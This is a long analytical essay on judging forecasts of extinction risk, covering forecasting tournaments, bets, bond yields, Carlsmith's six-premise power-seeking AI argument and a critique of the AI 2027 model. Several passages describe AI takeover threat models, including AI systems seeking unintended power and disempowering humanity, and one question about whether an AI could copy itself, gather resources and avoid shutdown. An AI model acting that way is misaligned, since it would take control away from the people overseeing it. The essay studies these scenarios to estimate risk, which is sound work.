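Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time for the score to be useful. An obvious substitute is to see who forecasts accurately on questions that resolve sooner, and trust those people about extinction too. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to test whether this works. It asked the same people about the next few years and about 2100, and some of the short-term questions have now resolved.

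### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the AI results gives the figures quoted earlier, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The post almost certainly swaps the two counts, which would make the correct figures 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

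Matt Clancy describes the four stages in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

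The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. For later years, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would say. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

The table gives median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
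|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| A natural pathogen does the same | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both dangers. (The experts' nuclear figure comes from a reader's comment on the tournament's announcement.) Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so the disagreement can't be entirely about AI.

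The experts' medians should be treated with some caution. According to readers of the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten quotes his complaint that the organisers had people debate too many questions, 59 in all, when he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones. That makes it less surprising that neither side persuaded the other.

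### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. That difference could easily be luck. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

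Individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. As with Finley's tornadoes, many of the questions were about unlikely events, and others were about quantities that move slowly, so predicting no change was hard to beat. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the participants than it would be on other questions.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

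The AI questions went worst. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, and the superforecasters gave lower ones.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
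| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four events are closely related, since all of them turned out as they did largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone, favouring the experts by perhaps three or four to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to one, but we could do that only if the events were unrelated.

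The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have done relatively well on AI and badly on climate, but an overall score would not show this difference.

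The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress does not by itself discredit their low estimate of extinction from AI, because most of their disagreement with the experts would remain even if they accepted that AGI was coming soon. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked both groups to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The comparison is rough, because the question that assumed AGI by 2070 asked about extinction from any cause, not only from AI.

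### What a correlation near zero can show

The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't lean clearly toward higher or lower estimates, so listening only to them wouldn't settle the argument.

That is a real result, and it should stop anyone from dismissing one camp as bad forecasters. It is much weaker evidence that short-range skill has nothing to do with extinction estimates. A score on 38 questions is partly skill and partly luck, and luck pulls a correlation towards zero:

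expected correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that more skilled forecasters give lower estimates of extinction risk, with a correlation of −0.3, and that skill accounts for 20% of the variation in scores. The expected correlation between scores and extinction estimates would then be about −0.3 × √0.2 = −0.13. With 169 people, chance alone can produce correlations as large as ±0.15, so the study could easily miss the link between skill and estimates. The outcomes of several of the 38 questions also rose or fell together, so the scores contain less information about skill than 38 independent questions would provide.

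The participants also differed little in skill. Nearly all of them were good forecasters by ordinary standards, which makes it hard to see what effect skill has, just as height wouldn't seem to matter much in basketball to someone who watched only professionals.

A correlation can also miss a pattern. Suppose the two most accurate of six forecasters both put the risk of extinction at 5%, two others say 1%, and the last two say 9%. Accuracy and estimates are uncorrelated, but a reader would want to know that the best two agreed. Finding this pattern requires comparing how widely estimates spread among accurate and inaccurate forecasters, because both groups average 5%.

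The biggest difficulty is that the two sides barely disagree about the near future. In a 2025 journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so early scores can't separate them from the sceptics. Karger and colleagues suspect that people drift towards forecasts that support their existing views when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the result. The tournament data also fit a more charitable explanation, that worried people expect the danger to begin only when AI is far more capable and so have no reason to forecast anything unusual before then.

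A different contest might also have picked out different people. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that several forecasters whom Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had singled out for doing well in his 2023 contest gave higher estimates of catastrophe from AI than the average superforecaster. They included the forecasting group Samotsvety. The commenter rightly cautioned that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias might have influenced its selection, but the example is still a reason not to assume that accurate forecasters all share one view.

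### What 2030 could add

The next large batch of questions settles in 2030 and will mainly show whether the people who did well over two or three years also do well over eight. If they do, there will be better reason to think that forecasting skill lasts over longer periods, though eight years is still far short of 78. More settled questions will also reduce the effect of luck on each person's score.

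Superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts on most of the 2030 questions. Both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, and they differed little on how AI would score on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY by then. They differed more on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to one. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and experts gave 0.35%, so if this doesn't happen, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to one.

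### Predicting other people's predictions

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reward careful answers to questions that may never have a known answer. Their method divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and get near the truth can best match that median by doing the same.

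People can also match one another's answers with little effort. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after building a serious model. Once they settle on any of these answers, none of them gains by changing alone. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that Anna always does the serious work and that the others know somebody will. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the same work, provided that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

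That last condition fails for extinction. A forecaster who has worked hard may believe the risk is 10% but know that the other team's median will be about 1%. To win the prize, she should say 1% instead of the 10% she believes. If she cares as much about being right as about matching the others, and the penalty grows with the square of each error, her best answer is 5.5%, halfway between her own estimate and theirs.

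Private knowledge creates the same temptation, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster who has read an obscure article that the other team hasn't seen does best to ignore it. They propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, expresses more doubt about this solution, because one expert's knowledge may never change the other group's median even if somebody there has it. The rule works badly for a lone expert who understands something that most forecasters misjudge, and on extinction each camp believes that it is in that position.

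Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people from an online panel to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The scores below are medians, and lower is better.

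| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| 17 superforecasters, with prizes for accuracy | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Matching worked as well as rewarding accuracy on central forecasts. It did significantly worse on the whole range, from each person's 5% point to their 95% point, which the paper's summary leaves out. However, the measure used for the whole range is a poor one, because it adds up the squared distance of all five points from the true value and so rewards people for giving narrow ranges. In the paper's example, someone forecasts a temperature with points at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, the true value is 75, and the penalty is 1,125. Putting all five points at 80 would have reduced the penalty to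 125, even though nobody should be that certain about a temperature forecast.

The experiment shows that people will try to match the forecasts of a panel they respect. It can't show that doing so makes forecasts for 2100 more accurate, because the superforecasters on that panel were good at short-term questions, and nobody knows whether any panel can forecast extinction accurately.

In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what superforecasters and experts would forecast. Those who predicted these forecasts best gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the fifth of them who best predicted others' forecasts. Among experts, the median was 3% overall and 0.24% for the best fifth.

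The Forecasting Research Institute thinks skill at predicting other people's forecasts would be a reason to favour the lower estimates if it goes with skill at predicting the world, which is plausible but unproved at long range. The best fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters also came out ahead because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have been reporting what their friends think.

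Part of the pattern could come from the arithmetic. People often assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk in the tournament overestimated other people's forecasts of it. Suppose everyone guesses that the superforecasters' median equals their own estimate. Someone who believes 0% will miss the true median of 0.38% by 0.38 percentage points, while someone who believes 10% will miss it by 9.62. If misses are measured in percentage points, people with very low estimates can't miss by much, so they will seem good at predicting their colleagues' views whatever the real risk is.

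### Early questions that divide the camps

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds about extinction. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for plausible events that would greatly shift their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe about extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

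A good question is about an event that is both informative and reasonably likely. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2%. She gives one event a 10% chance, and her forecast would move to 11% if it happened and 1% if it didn't. (These are consistent, since 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.) On average, she expects her forecast to move by 1.8 percentage points. A second event would move it to 50%, but she gives that event a one in a thousand chance, so she expects to move by only about 0.1 points. The question about the first event is therefore much more useful.

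Among questions that settle by 2030, the superforecasters judged those from the interviews to be, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. One of the best is whether AI systems will take away people's ordinary rights on a large scale by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or by keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. But even the top question, about mass deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response by 2050, scored only about 6% on a scale where 100% is the most informative a question can be.

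A question that moves both camps in the same direction may leave them just as far apart. In the invented example below, a worried forecaster gives some alarming event a 60% chance by 2030, and a sceptic gives it 5%.

| | Worried forecaster's chance of extinction | Sceptic's chance of extinction | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points | 200 |
| If the event happens | 30% | 1% | 29 points | 30 |
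| If it doesn't | 5% | 0.05% | About 5 points | About 95 |

If the event happens, the sceptic's probability of extinction rises tenfold. The gap between the two forecasters then grows in percentage points, but the ratio between their probabilities shrinks. The event would still test the forecasters, because the worried one thought it 12 times as likely as the sceptic did.

In its 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts to find the questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. One of the best they found, after weeks of searching, was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about one percentage point of the roughly 20 between the groups.

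The two camps also want different evidence. In the *Conditional Trees* study, superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also cared about how capable AI had become and whether anyone had managed to align it. The experts who took part were already worried about AI and the superforecasters were rather sceptical, so we cannot tell whether the difference comes from their opinions or their training.

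All of these numbers also depend on people's promises about how they will react. A sceptic who says in 2023 that a certain event would raise her estimate tenfold may, when it happens, find reasons why it doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether people change their minds as they said they would. Publishing the promises is useful even before then, because it makes it easier to notice when someone quietly breaks one.

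### Bets paid in advance

An ordinary bet on extinction is pointless for the pessimist, who couldn't collect after winning. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose unbeaten record came up earlier, got around this in January 2017 by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that misaligned AI is likely to kill everyone, must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

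The pessimist gets the benefit while there is still time to enjoy it, and both men have something to lose by misjudging the risk. But the bet is also a loan, and that makes it hard to read. If money can earn a real return of r a year elsewhere, and p is the chance that AI ends the world in time, the bet is even when:

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p)

| Real yearly return available elsewhere | Chance of the end at which the bet is even |
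|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone who would otherwise borrow at more than 5.5% above inflation should take Yudkowsky's side of the bet even if they are certain the world will survive. The bet therefore doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 was more likely than not. His half-joking reason for betting was that Caplan always wins his bets, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. Either man could also afford to bet $100 for fun. A larger bet would be more revealing, but the lender would then have to worry that someone who expects the world to end might not keep enough money to repay.

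Bets of this kind work best when the pessimist expects disaster soon and thinks it likely, so they are poorly suited to the tournament's disagreement. Suppose a superforecaster who puts extinction by 2100 at 1% pays $100 now to an expert who puts it at 6%. Ignoring interest, the superforecaster wants at least $101 back in 2100, and the expert will agree to repay anything under about $106. Over 74 years, that $5 gap comes to about 0.07% a year, so a slight difference in the returns they can get on savings would matter more than their disagreement about extinction. Neither is likely to live until repayment is due.

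### What interest rates can reveal

The bond market is in effect a very large set of loans between people with different views of the future. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that it contained a forecast about AI. (The initials stand for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect AI to make everyone rich have little reason either, because an extra dollar will mean less to them later. In both cases people save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge higher interest. In a standard economic model, the real rate, meaning interest after inflation, is roughly:

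real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + a × growth

Here *a* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 0.5%, growth is 1.5% and *a* is 1, the rate is 2%. Adding a 3% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 5%, and growth of 30% a year, a level often used to define transformative AI, would raise it above 30%. When the three economists wrote, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid about 1.5%. They concluded that investors weren't expecting AI to cause either extinction or such rapid growth in the next few decades, and that anyone who disagreed should be able to profit from it.

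There are several objections to this. A low rate may show only that most investors hadn't thought about the matter. Shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that train most AI models, rose more than tenfold in the three years after January 2023, so investors don't seem to have foreseen even the demand for AI hardware. The few who did expect upheaval may have had too little money to move the price of government debt. A bet on higher rates can pay off before a disaster only if other investors come to expect upheaval first, and the winnings are of limited use to someone who expects everyone to die. Workers who fear for their jobs may also save more, which pushes rates down.

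A rise would be hard to interpret too. The same 30-year rate had climbed to around 2.5% by 2025, but central banks had raised interest rates and governments were borrowing heavily, and either could explain the increase. Even a rise that AI certainly caused wouldn't show whether investors expected extinction or abundance, because either expectation would raise rates.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried a sharper test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They looked at US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, when investors had just learned something new about AI and much else had stayed the same. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Yields should have risen if each new model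 had frightened investors or convinced them that abundance was near. However, the study covered few releases, and other news also moves bond yields in the same weeks.

Even in a perfect market, interest rates would differ too little to settle the dispute between superforecasters and experts. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 6% chance of extinction adds about 0.08 percentage points to the interest rate, and the superforecasters' 1% adds about 0.01. Long-term yields can move by that difference in a single day.

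## Checking the reasoning behind an estimate

A reader can check how a forecaster arrived at an estimate of extinction risk, even though tournaments, bets and bond prices can't show whose estimate is right. Checking is easiest when the forecaster has written down every step.

### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument for one route to disaster into six premises about what happens by 2070. In this route, AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

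| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
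| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Small disagreements add up quickly in a calculation like this. If we raise every premise by ten percentage points and cap the last at 100%, we get:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.13

Lowering the probability of each premise by ten percentage points gives 1.6%. Two people could find each other's numbers reasonable at every step and still reach final estimates that differ eightfold. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%.

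The table also shows which premises are worth arguing about. Convincing Carlsmith that premise 6 was certain would raise his estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while convincing him that premise 3 was certain would raise it to about 13%.

A common objection to multiplying the probabilities of many steps is that it lowers the final estimate whatever the subject. Carlsmith discusses this problem, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Many people hesitate to give any step a probability above 90%. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, and twenty multiply to 12%.

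People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Premise 5 applies to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, so someone who estimates it with today's world in mind will probably give too low a number. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives of premise 2. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

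The reply to the objection is that removing steps can hide assumptions. A forecaster who answers only "Will AI take over by 2070?" still assumes that somebody builds the systems, that they go wrong and that people fail to stop them. Suppose she says 30%, but then gives those three steps probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 10%. At least one of her answers needs to change, and she would not have noticed the inconsistency if she had answered only the single question.

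Carlsmith tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. This agreement is weak reassurance, because he tried to keep his numbers consistent and admits he was used to thinking in six steps. A better test would randomly split a group of forecasters between the two versions, as AI Impacts did with its survey wordings.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but argued that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe are very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each step averages 50%, so the overall risk is 12.5%. But in half of the cases the risk is under 1%, and almost three-quarters of the 12.5% comes from the one case in eight where every step has a 90% probability.

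Someone deciding whether to insure against this catastrophe should still use 12.5%, because that is its probability given what anyone knows. The spread shows that research into which case we are in could change the estimate greatly.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculated risk is correct only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe, A the case in which the argument is sound, and ¬A the case in which it isn't. The overall probability is then:

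P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

P(X|A) means the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only one of these numbers that a safety report normally gives. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it does, we think the catastrophe unlikely, and give that one in a thousand as well:

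P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the report, so it would hardly have changed if the report's figure had been one in a trillion.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study that estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

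An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

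*Probing the Improbable* uses the particle collider as its main example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. An influential 1999 study put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, based on how often natural collisions in space would have produced strangelets and destroyed stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

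In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored the survivors' bias discussed earlier. Ord and colleagues consider this a real flaw, while Thomas thinks such corrections are mistaken. Whichever side is right, some experts have published a faulty argument about whether a machine could destroy the Earth.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about tiny black holes. A 2008 safety study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each of which works if the ones before it fail:

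1. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once.
2. Any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped and kept the ones that cosmic rays make, and it has come to no harm.
3. If they were stable and had no charge, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The three arguments here share some physics, so one mistake could undermine more than one of them, but together they are much more reliable than any one alone. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

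Ord and colleagues also worked out how sure we would need to be that the experiment was safe. If society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths from it, then with a world population of 6.5 billion, the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it was unsound would have to be under 0.15%. They thought nobody had good grounds for such a figure, and wanted further study. The collider's years of running without disaster since then tell us little about the size of the risk, because that record was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

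Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil, for example, won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong. Even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

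For AI, the correction is smaller and can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose we give Carlsmith's argument a 30% chance of being badly flawed. His 5% estimate then falls to 3.8% if the risk given a flawed argument is 1%, and rises to 9.5% if that risk is 20%. The same formula lowers very high estimates. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of doom, but they think it has a 20% chance of being wrong and would estimate 10% in that case, their overall estimate should be about 81%.

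### An audit of the *AI 2027* model

Few forecasts receive an audit as thorough as the one titotal (2025) gave the model behind *AI 2027*. For *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, a computational physicist, read the model's code as well as its description.

The model forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when they will be long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

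The authors gave about a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, apart from the effect of AI speeding up research. They gave another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all the doublings on that curve is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ...) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, however short it was at the start. A Reddit user tried starting the model at 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The median moved only to 2035. An infinite value doesn't break the model, because it stops using the curve once the horizon is long enough. But the result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the authors had used unchanged in every run without giving much reason for it.

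titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3% to 30%. In the second method, which the authors preferred, they described fitting a curve to scores on a test called RE-Bench to find when AI would master it. The code didn't use that curve. It used dates that each forecaster had chosen, and Lifland explained that the curve had merely informed them. titotal first called this part of the write-up a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in one of its tables.

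The most useful part of the critique is a set of six growth curves, all of which arguably fit the 11 measurements then available.

| Assumption about time horizons | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's numbers | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
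| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these curves. The table shows that the measurements alone could not choose between 2026 and never, so the forecast depended on the authors' reasons for preferring one curve. By spring 2026 the best measured horizon was about 3 hours. That is roughly three times what METR's long-run pace would have produced, but far too short for the first two rows.

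The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in its AI 2027 timelines model. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the model's poor fit to the past largely to a bug, and fixing that bug moved the median date nine months later. Fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few the project found itself, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

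The AI Futures Project calls this sort of correction normal in a young field, but it was large, nearly doubling the expected wait from 28 months to 55. Still, the scenario required only that 2027 be a plausible year, and 30% is enough to support that.

The authors kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more weight. A task's length is the time a human needs to complete it. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. They also argue that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

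A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's next model replied that an AI needs only a horizon longer than a human career to be superhuman. Chess programs surpassed human players long ago without becoming infinitely good. The authors' definition of a horizon partly answers this objection, because it compares AI with humans and doesn't require unlimited ability. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, that doesn't show that the doublings were already getting shorter in 2025, or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

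Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asks for too much. Publishing the code made the argument possible, but didn't guarantee that readers would find the mistakes. One reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had already run the code, distrusted the superexponential curve and set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the other faults.

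The later model lets users switch off the assumption that successive doublings get shorter. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project turned to coding speed and revenue because it saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland's estimate of the required horizon had risen from 10 years to about 125, even though an automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder.

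The forecasters also adjust for mistakes they haven't found. An earlier version of the model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he said 2030. In August their colleague Brendan Halstead put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the new model's 70%. These adjustments apply the formula of Ord and colleagues by instinct, so the published dates are partly judgement even when a model produced the first estimate.

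### Three routes to a probability

Some critics think that no amount of checking can make estimates of the probability of extinction from AI reliable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, so a forecaster must be able to justify an estimate to a sceptic. They see three ways to do this.

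The first method is induction, or counting similar past events. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, none of which shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to the AI we have now.

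The second route is to deduce the estimate from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because physicists can relate the size of asteroids to how often they hit Earth and how much damage they do. No comparable theory exists for how AI and governments will develop.

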